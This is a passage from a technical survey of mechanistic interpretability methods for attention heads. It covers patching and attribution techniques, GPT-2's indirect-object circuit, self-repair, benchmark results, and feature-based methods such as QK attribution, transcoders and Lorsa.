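where $u' - u$ is the change in the sender's output between the two prompts and $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient of the output measure with respect to $v$'s input. The score estimates what would happen if only $v$ received the changed output and everything after $v$ responded. It treats the slopes of all later components as constant. A variant called EAP-IG uses integrated gradients instead, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends it as the default. The toolkit also includes ACDC, a search without gradients that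 removes edges one by one as long as performance on the task stays within a tolerance.

Attribution patching approximates exact patching and can miss important heads. On GPT-2's greater-than task, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that it recovers 70.1% of the five heads that exact patching ranks as most important. A correction that uses second derivatives raises this to 83.2%.

| Method | Effect measured | Held fixed | Cost |
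|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Direct, on the logits | Final divisor and all later components | One forward pass for all heads |
| Activation patching | Total | Nothing after the head | One forward pass per head |
| Path patching | Direct up to the receiver, total after it | All other heads on the way to the receiver | Several forward passes per route |
| Attribution patching | Total, estimated | Slopes of all later components | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all heads |

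### The indirect-object circuit

In the classic demonstration, Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. On sentences of this kind, the model gives the indirect object a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference is 3.56.

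The researchers worked backwards from the output, using path patching to the logits to find three heads that raise the right name's logit and two that lower it. The three that raise it, called "name movers", put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check that name movers copy names in general, the researchers passed the residual stream at a name's position through each head's OV circuit and on to the vocabulary. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

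Next, they patched paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads that steer attention away from "John". Patching the inputs of those four heads then led to heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
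| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal by attending to the position after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads carry two kinds of information, the repeated name and its position. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one signal was reversed or random. The resulting logit difference was close to $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{tok}$ is 0 for a random name. Position therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name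 does.

They then test in three ways how well the circuit $C$ accounts for the whole model $M$. Let $F$ be the average logit difference when all heads outside a given set take their average values.

- **Faithfulness** compares $F(C)$ with $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.
- **Completeness** requires the two to stay close when both lose the same heads $K$, so that $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every $K$ in the circuit. It was small for random sets and for whole classes, but a search for bad cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.
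- **Minimality** requires every head to matter once some other set is gone. Each head passed with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, so some contribute very little.

The completeness failures are serious because they mean that the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks. Measuring faithfulness can't replace testing for completeness. For example, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, but it was easier to prove incomplete than the larger one.

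The account did predict a new failure. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted before the last sentence, the model gave the wrong name, "John", a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the standard sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%.

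Later work revised several parts of this account. Work with sparse autoencoders indicated that the position signal records whether the repeated name came before or after "and". Wang and colleagues had speculated that the negative heads hedge the model's prediction, but *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains them as heads that suppress a name because earlier heads already promote it. Automatic searches also find different circuits depending on details that should not matter. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC's circuits for this task change substantially with the order in which it visits a layer's heads, and that EAP's vary with the names in the prompts.

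### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because heads that had previously done little began to promote the right name. A researcher who judged heads only by the damage from removing them would therefore conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

McGrath and colleagues (2023) found the same compensation when they removed whole layers, and called it the Hydra effect. Their tests covered a single dataset of factual statements. Rushing and Nanda then measured it for single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B and several other models. They define self-repair as the change in the logit that the loss of the head's direct effect does not account for:

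$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta \mathrm{DE}_{head}$$

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Because self-repair varies this much, no fixed correction to a patching score can account for it.

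Part of the repair needs no backup component at all. Removing a head usually shortens the final residual stream, so the normalisation divisor falls from $S$ to $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP run in parallel, nothing else can respond, and the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}_{head}$$

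With an original logit of 15 and a ratio of 1.02, losing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation. Another part comes from a few MLP neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components wrote, and have less to erase when the head is removed. The negative heads in the indirect-object circuit behave similarly, and *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair there to them. The backup heads use a different mechanism.

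Direct logit attribution avoids the problem because it removes nothing, but it still misses indirect effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a change to patching instead. While they patch one set of heads, they hold some later heads at their original values so that these cannot compensate, and they average the results over many choices of which later heads to hold. In the indirect-object task, the backup heads score 0.74 and the name movers 0.14 with ordinary patching. When later heads are held fixed, the name movers score higher, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backup heads.

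The corrected ranking fits the circuit much better, but it measures what a head contributes while the rest of the model behaves as before. Ordinary patching measures what happens if the head is lost. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs the second measurement, because for that purpose the backups matter as much as the name movers.

### The choice of ablation

Removing a head means replacing its output with another value, and the head's score depends on the value chosen. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may rely on the head's average output. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used averages instead. They averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over sentences with a repeated name would still contain the information that a name is repeated.

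Normalisation adds to the differences between ablation methods. Rushing and Nanda studied one last-layer head of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation divisor shrank on 90.66% of these tokens after replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 98.75% with its average output, and on all of them with zero. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been promoting that token.

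The most common choice now is the head's value on a matched counterfactual prompt, as in activation patching. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, note in its favour that the head then only takes values it would actually produce. But the counterfactual also determines what the score measures. If it replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, so heads that only recognise which names are present will count as important.

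In their results for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, EAP's error was 0.03 when ablating with counterfactual values, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with values optimised to do the least harm. The benchmark's own test uses counterfactual values, so this comparison favours methods that use them too. A circuit score therefore means little unless it is reported with the ablation used.

### Heads on ordinary text

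A head's score on one task also doesn't show what it does elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for viewing a head's attention across a broad sample of text, and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper re-examines heads that earlier studies had labelled from a single task.

One of these, an early head, helps the model compute the width of a line of text. On varied text it does three unrelated things. It attends from one newline to the previous one, from the second half of a split word to the first, and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them. The head's internal activations for the three behaviours form separate clusters. Reading examples was still not enough to describe the year behaviour exactly. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

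Another head had been labelled for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. It seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. Its activations form one continuous cloud, and Luger and colleagues guess that it has a single general behaviour, though they are not fully convinced.

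A controlled test of a third head used 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. However, many of the head's strongest examples in real text do not follow this pattern, and some are not about places.

These findings cast more doubt on the labels given to heads than on their attribution scores. A head's output can vary in many directions, so one head can contribute to unrelated behaviours in ways that later components can tell apart. When the line-width head matters on a prompt about a year, its score on that prompt is still correct, but it would be wrong to call it a "year head" or to expect that removing it affects only years. All four case studies in *HeadVis* come from one model and were chosen for what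 they illustrate, so they don't show how common each kind of head is.

### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues compares methods for finding circuits of heads and whole MLPs. Its tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions (ARC). Each method ranks the model's components or edges, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness $f$ of the top-ranked circuit at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. Two summaries describe the resulting curve:

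$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $k$ is the share of edges in the circuit. CPR is higher if circuits perform the task well, and CMD is closer to zero if they behave like the full model. The table gives CMD for selected cases. Its last column comes from a small model trained to contain a known circuit, and gives the chance that a method ranks an edge in that circuit above one outside it.

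| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Llama-3.1, indirect object | Llama-3.1, ARC (easy) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
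| Whole components, gradient | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Whole components, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Scoring edges works far better than scoring whole heads and MLPs, partly because including a head counts as including all its outgoing edges. But the result also suggests that the useful unit is often one of a head's connections. Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than its approximations on Qwen, and worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

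Three teams submitted eight methods to a shared task on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the scores of several methods gave the strongest CPR results. On indirect objects in GPT-2, for example, this approach reached 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG alone. Another team got very good CMD scores by discarding edges whose contribution changed sign between samples of the data.

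A CPR above 1 means that some circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, usually because they leave out components that oppose it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues object to rewarding such circuits. They also point out that both summaries give circuits with 50% of the components as much weight as very small ones, though nearly any ranking recovers the behaviour with half the components. They add tests of whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour and whether the removal leaves other tasks unaffected. Their method outperformed the gradient methods on both tests, across five tasks and three models.

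A method that ranks well on MIB may not find a small working circuit on other tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares methods on a different task. On the four larger of its five models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. EAP-IG's circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC's to become faithful.

### Attribution without intervention

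Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, trace indirect effects using one forward pass, without patching or gradients. Their method, UNPACK, starts from each component's direct effect on the answer and passes this credit back to the input tokens. At a head, it divides the credit among the attended positions, then divides each share among the earlier components that supplied the head's queries, keys and values. The second division is possible because the queries, keys and values are each a sum over components.

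On 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, UNPACK assigned the most credit to "Mary" in 97% of cases, compared with 21% when it traced only keys. It also recovered the three main connections between classes of heads that Wang and colleagues had found, including whether each ran through queries, keys or values. In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the strength scores behind the method predicted fairly well how much damage resulted from cutting a component off from later ones. Within a layer, the rank correlation between score and damage was 0.72–0.86 for links into attention and 0.86–0.96 for links into MLPs.

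The amounts of credit UNPACK assigns depend on choices that the model does not determine. Queries, keys and values each get a third of the credit, and a constant limits how much credit can grow when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. In a check on ten prompts, results were stable above a certain value of this constant, but removing the limit reversed one of the main findings, that the first "John" gets more credit than the second for promoting "John". Chen and colleagues evaluated the tracing only on the indirect-object task, where the right answer is known, so for now UNPACK is a low-compute way to suggest routes that patching can then test.

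### Scoring an MLP without opening it

All these methods can treat an MLP's output as another vector to score. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 still did the indirect-object task well when they removed any single MLP except the first, but could not do it when they removed all the later ones together. They did not explain the MLPs' role. Their circuit leaves out only heads, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) likewise keeps every MLP active when it uses the circuit as a reference. The 87% faithfulness therefore measures the 26 heads together with all of the model's MLPs.

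UNPACK also divides an MLP's credit among its neurons, but a neuron's share doesn't show what the neuron responds to. In the greater-than task, such scores can identify MLP 10 as important, but describing the comparison inside it required analyzing neurons or transcoder features.

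## Why a head attends where it does

Path patching can show that one head affects where another attends, but it doesn't identify the information that passes between them. Transcoder graphs show what information moves, but because they freeze attention patterns, they don't show why a head attended where it did. To explain this, researchers combine the two approaches by using features to describe what a real head's QK circuit compares.

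### The attention score as a sum over pairs of features

Before the softmax, a head's score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$, where $W_{QK}$ is short for $W_Q^\top W_K$. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in either residual-stream vector while the other stays fixed. Kamath and colleagues use this property in a method they call QK attribution. They train an SAE on the residual stream at each layer and write both vectors as sums of features:

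$$x_i = \sum_k f_k(i)\,d_k + \rho_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_l f_l(j)\,d_l + \rho_j$$

Here $f_k(i)$ is the activation of feature $k$ at position $i$, and $\rho$ is the SAE's constant vector plus its error term. Multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k,l} f_k(i)\,f_l(j)\;d_k^\top W_{QK}\,d_l + \sum_k f_k(i)\;d_k^\top W_{QK}\,\rho_j + \sum_l f_l(j)\;\rho_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_l + \rho_i^\top W_{QK}\,\rho_j$$

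These terms add up exactly to the score. If a feature at the query position has an activation of 2, a feature at the key position has an activation of 3, and $d_k^\top W_{QK}\,d_l$ is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. As with an edge between transcoder features, the weight of 0.5 is the same on every prompt. But the contribution depends on both activations, so removing either feature removes all of it. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, and researchers examine only those with the largest contributions.

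The derivation holds the normalisation divisors fixed. It also assumes that $W_{QK}$ is the same for all positions, but many models use rotary position embeddings, which make $W_{QK}$ depend on the distance between the two tokens. Kamath and colleagues expect the method to extend to these models.

The softmax converts a head's scores into attention weights that depend only on the differences between scores. If two positions score 3 and 1, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A pair of features that adds 2 to both scores leaves these weights unchanged, while one that adds 2 only to the higher score raises that position's weight to 0.98. Apart from differences in normalisation and position encoding, the product of a query-side feature with the SAE's constant vector on the key side adds the same amount to every position's score, so it has no effect on the pattern, however large it is.

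Explaining an attention pattern requires comparing the terms at several positions, including negative terms that keep the head from attending elsewhere. QK attribution provides all of these terms, but Kamath and colleagues still look for the important negative ones by hand because they have no automatic way to find them.

### Head loadings and the path problem

QK attribution describes one head at one pair of positions, so a researcher must first know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues find them by dividing the edges of an attribution graph among the heads. Take a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the SAE one layer later. The part of the edge that runs through attention is

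$$\sum_h f_s(j)\,f_t(i)\,\big(d_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\,d_s\big)\,A_{ij}^h$$

and each term is the loading of one head $h$. Suppose that $f_s$ is 2 and $f_t$ is 1. A head with an OV weight of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.9 has a loading of 0.9, and a head with an OV weight of 1 and an attention weight of 0.1 has a loading of 0.2. The first head accounts for about 82% of the total.

The formula uses the target's decoder direction $d_t$, whereas transcoder edges use the encoder direction. A transcoder's encoder is part of the replacement model, so it belongs in the explanation. Kamath and colleagues treat an SAE's encoder only as a way to infer how active a feature is.

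This division is simple only because the two features are one layer apart. In a transcoder graph, many layers can separate them, and at each layer the information can pass through any of the heads or stay in the residual stream. With 16 heads per layer there are 17 options at each layer, so five layers give $17^5$, or about 1.4 million, routes. Chains of heads can also pass through different intermediate positions, which adds more routes. Each edge in the graph sums over all these routes without listing them. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem, because heads can still lie between the layers where a feature writes and the layer where the target reads.

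Kamath and colleagues tried three ways to place features at every layer, so that no edge runs through a chain of heads. Several heads in one layer can still share an edge.

| Method | Where the features are | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoders | In a substitute for each attention layer | Errors build up across layers |
| SAEs on attention outputs | In what each attention layer writes, alongside transcoder features for the MLPs | Errors build up across layers |
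| SAEs on the residual stream | In the whole stream between layers | Edges through MLPs are no longer linear |

The researchers chose residual-stream SAEs. With the other two methods, the features describe what each layer adds, so a description of the stream at a late layer includes the errors of all earlier layers. In practice, error nodes dominated the attributions. A residual-stream SAE is fitted to the whole stream at its own layer, so its error doesn't include those of earlier layers.

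The drawback is that edges through MLPs are again gradients, which is the problem transcoders were meant to remove. The choice suits prompts where the main question is where the model attends, but the resulting graph is a poorer guide to what the MLPs compute.

### Induction, multiple choice and the colour of a banana

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompts included two for which transcoder graphs had shown what the model copied but not why. One is the text about "Aunt Sally" that stops after a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Completing a repeated sequence like this is called induction.

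The heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the final token seem to combine two rules, attending to names in general and more specifically to the names of aunts and uncles. "Sally" carries the information that it is an aunt's name because of heads earlier in the model, where "first name" features on "Sally" interact with features on "Aunt" for a title that precedes a name. These earlier heads then copy to "Sally" the information that the previous token was "Aunt".

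To test this account, the researchers scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in the input to the QK circuits of the chosen heads. The heads could still copy the same information from "Sally", so any change had to come from where they attended. When the researchers removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

The test required changing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect self-repair, in which later heads begin attending to "Sally" when the changed heads stop. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these features direct attention to the name, but it doesn't show that any one head is responsible.

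A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows that one head can make several comparisons at once. After a second "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" interact with features on "Sue" that mark it as a token following "Mary". Features for the names of aunts and uncles at the two positions also interact. The cross terms between these two comparisons are weak, so the attention score is a sum of at least two separate matches.

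The other prompt is the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, where the correct option is B, 1945. The heads that attend to option B respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of the attention score comes from multiplying these features by a constant on the query side. That part can affect the attention pattern because the key-side features vary between positions. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the text calls for choosing an option.

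Suppressing "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and adding them to the tokens of A or C reportedly produced results that supported the mechanism. How the model determines that 1945 is correct remains largely unexplained. Features for 1945 and for the end of the war contribute, but error nodes obscure the inputs that come from other tokens.

Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers a yes-or-no question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Surprisingly, they found no clear evidence that the model works out a banana's colour and compares it with the stated one. When they changed "yellow" to "red" in the prompt, broadly similar features on "banana" fed the features that lead to the answer, so the source features alone don't explain why one answer is "Yes" and the other "No".

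The difference is in which heads carry the edges. The heads that the researchers call concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, while discordance heads do so when they do not. In the QK attributions, the yellow–banana pair raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, and the red–banana pair does the opposite. The comparison therefore happens in the attention scores, which a graph with frozen attention leaves out.

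On the "yellow" prompt, the researchers then suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature in the query input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head also changed the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took larger changes than the reverse, perhaps because several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement, while one mismatch is enough to reject it.

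The same heads behave similarly when the question is whether 18 + 5 = 23. A feature for numbers five apart interacts with the "5", and again the model doesn't clearly compute the sum first. This makes the heads less likely to be specific to fruit and colours, but two kinds of statement are too few to show how general they are.

### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

A different use of features is to describe what attention layers write. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE for each attention layer of GPT-2 small. Its input is the outputs of all the layer's heads joined into one long vector, before $W_O$ maps them into the residual stream. A feature can therefore draw on several heads, and its decoder direction has one slice $d_{k,h}$ for each. The share of feature $k$ that belongs to head $h$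 is

$$\frac{\lVert d_{k,h}\rVert}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d_{k,h'}\rVert}$$

The SAEs had between 3 and 21 active features per token. When the researchers replaced one layer's output with its reconstruction, the model kept 76–99% of the prediction accuracy it would lose if that output were set to zero. They judged about 80% of a sample of features interpretable. An SAE for one layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model did somewhat worse, even with 90 active features per token. It preserved 75% of the accuracy, and they judged 66% of the sampled features interpretable.

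For each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, they then looked at the ten features with the largest share. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of heads have at least two unrelated roles. The estimate depends on human judgement, but an experiment without SAEs supported it for one head. Removing that head damaged both digit copying and web address completion more than removing any other head in layer 10.

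The features can also distinguish heads that look redundant. Two heads in layer 5 both perform induction, but the top features of one involve matches of at least two tokens. To check this, the researchers replaced the earlier of the matching tokens in real text with a random token. That head's average attention to the token induction predicts fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's stayed at 0.43.

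Kissane and colleagues' main result concerns the position signal in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. Path patching had not revealed what information this signal carries. In layer 5, they found three SAE features whose removal clearly reduced the model's preference for the right name. All three activate on repeated names, and they depend on whether the name first appeared before or after the "and" in a phrase like "Mary and John".

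They tested this idea without the SAE by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. One set of sentences changed the names and added text in two places, but kept the repeated name and the word "and" in the same order. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, relative to zeroing the outputs. Another set changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%. The signal therefore depends on the word "and", not just on how far apart the names are.

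Here the features led to a hypothesis that the heads' attention patterns had not suggested, and a test on the original model confirmed it. But attention-output SAEs describe only what heads write, and Kissane and colleagues leave the QK circuits unexplained. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues combined such SAEs with cross-layer transcoders in attribution graphs and found the extra features only moderately useful, because many resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

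### Features that span several heads

Many features of attention-output SAEs draw on more than one head, which suggests that attention has its own form of superposition. A single operation might involve several heads, each of which also takes part in many others. Jermyn and colleagues studied this with multi-token transcoders. Each feature has an encoder at the source position, a decoder at the destination and a learned weight $\lambda_{k,h}$ for every head. The output at position $i$ is, apart from a constant,

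$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h \lambda_{k,h}\,A_{ij}^h\Big) f_k(j)$$

The inner sum is the feature's attention pattern, a weighted mix of the patterns of the model's heads. An extra "head" attends only to the current token, so the transcoder can also represent computation that doesn't move information between tokens.

They trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Features for induction mostly use heads already known to perform induction, and features with similar head weights tend to have related roles. When each feature could use only one head, the transcoders needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers consider this moderate evidence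 for attention superposition and ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary.

Multi-token transcoders take their attention patterns from the model, so they can show which heads move a feature but not why those heads attend where they do. To learn the patterns as well, Jermyn and colleagues tried to write each head's scores as

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_k q_k(i)\,g_k(j)$$

where $q_k$ and $g_k$ are the activations of a query feature and its matching key feature. Each query feature interacts with only one key feature, so there would be far fewer pairs to read than in QK attribution. But they could not match the true patterns closely with a small number of active features. About a thousand induction features did nearly all the work, and adding more features did not help. They suspect that pairs of single directions are too simple for the task.

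Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), a method from 2025, replaces the attention layer with a much wider one that computes its own patterns. It is the closest counterpart to a transcoder for attention. A Lorsa layer has thousands of heads, each with its own query and key matrices but only a single number to move from each position. The activation of head $h$ at position $i$ is

$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h\,\big(w_V^h\big)^{\!\top} x_j$$

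and the head writes $z_i^h$ times a fixed direction. Only a few heads are active at each position, so each one acts like a feature. Jermyn and colleagues had tried a similar design and found some interpretable heads, but they could not train it well.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines Lorsa with transcoders to cover both the attention and the MLPs of a model from the Leela Chess Zero project. The model represents a chess position as 64 tokens, one for each square. The researchers replaced the 32 heads in each of its 15 layers with 16,384 Lorsa heads, 30 of them active per square. In every layer, the transcoders and Lorsas explained more than 60% of the variance, and the average size of the error was less than 30% of the average size of the true output. In the middle layers, Lorsas explained less of the variance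 than transcoders did.

Their main example is a position where White can checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. The model gave this move a probability of 28.75%. Three Lorsa heads in different layers carry information from d3 to h7. Cutting that attention in all three lowered the probability only to 23.35%, while subtracting twice their normal contribution lowered it to 0.7%. The smaller change is the better estimate of how much the move depended on these heads, because the stronger intervention does much more than remove the information. The researchers suggest that other features serve the same function.

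Another Lorsa head marks squares that an enemy rook defends. Copying its activation onto h7, as if a rook defended that square, lowered the probability to 9.32%. Both results fit the rules of chess, which provide an independent check that is rarely available for text. Three players also rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how consistently features responded to one thing. Lorsa heads averaged 3.73, transcoder features 4.15 and MLP neurons 2.05.

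Lorsa only partly explains why a head attends where it does, because a Lorsa head's attention pattern comes from its own QK circuit, which still needs explaining and may not work like the model's. Lin and colleagues reduced this concern by intervening in the original model, but they tested only a few features this way.

Methods that learn features from attention outputs also waste much of their capacity. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, link this to how few dimensions the outputs occupy. They measure the effective rank of a set of activations,

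$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value's share of the total. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held in several families of models. In Llama-3.1-8B, 39.1% of the dimensions of a middle layer's attention output were enough to recover 99% of the loss in prediction accuracy from removing it.

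Training normally starts from random feature directions, which point partly into dimensions that the outputs hardly use, and many of these features never become active. In an SAE with a million features on this attention output, 87% were dead, meaning they never activated over 10 million tokens. Starting all features within the dimensions in use, together with an optimiser designed for sparse activity, reduced this to less than 1%. The same starting method also left fewer dead heads in Lorsa. Wang and colleagues have not established why a low effective rank would leave features dead, but the improvement makes a connection likely.

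### Finding signals without a dictionary

Dictionaries are costly to train and leave errors, so some researchers look for the relevant directions in the heads' own weights. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduce a method called ACC++ that starts from the singular value decomposition

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top$$

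The score is then a sum over pairs of directions, where $u_k$ reads from the query position and $v_k$ from the key position. The residual stream is also a sum, with one term for each earlier component, so every combination of a component and a direction is a possible signal.

To explain why a head attends from $i$ to $j$, ACC++ uses integrated gradients to rank these signals by their effect on the attention weight $A_{ij}$. It then removes the strongest signal, recomputes the weight, and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation. Applying the same steps to the heads that sent those signals gives a circuit for one prompt. Because the method uses the weight after the softmax, it accounts for competing positions, which QK attribution leaves to the reader. It also needs only one forward pass of the model.

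An earlier version, ACC, used the scores before the softmax and chose components and directions separately. The table compares the average size of the circuits that the two methods found on the indirect-object task.

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable signals, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
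| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The last column uses a lenient test of interpretability. A language model wrote a description of each signal from the texts where it was strongest. The signal counted as interpretable if the description fitted those texts more often than random ones, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The largest of the three models scored lowest, so it is unclear whether the signals would be interpretable in models of the size people use today.

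The circuits varied with the prompt in ways that make sense. In GPT-2 they fell into two groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second in the opening pair. In Pythia they varied more with the wording. One of GPT-2's name movers received different signals in the two groups. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked that name with a signal automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". This fits Kissane and colleagues' finding about "and", although the two methods differ in both training and units.

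When Franco and colleagues gave a multilingual model the same task in four languages, its circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. This suggests that the languages shared some signals but not others. ACC++ cannot explain why an MLP produced a signal, so its paths end at the MLP. A transcoder for that MLP could in principle continue them.

Another approach from 2026, contrastive covariances, starts from a property that the researcher suspects a head compares, such as the category of a word. The researcher collects pairs of query and key vectors that agree on the property and pairs that do not, and computes

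$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}_{\text{agree}}\big[q\,k^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{disagree}}\big[q\,k^\top\big]$$

If all other properties vary in the same way in both sets, they cancel in $\Delta C$, and its leading singular vectors give the directions in which the head compares the chosen property. Projecting a query and a key onto these directions gives the property's share of the score. The method doesn't require a dictionary, but it can only find comparisons that researchers already think to test.

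Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) divides the weights themselves into parts. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

each of which reads one direction and writes another. Training looks for pieces such that only a few matter on any given input. The model's output must stay nearly the same when the other pieces are removed, even if an adversary chooses the most damaging way to remove them. A matrix that holds the weights of all the heads in a layer can have pieces that extend across several heads, and VPD did find attention computations spread over several heads. Multi-token transcoders pointed the same way, but they are a separate network trained to imitate the attention layer, whereas the pieces in VPD add up to the model's own weights.

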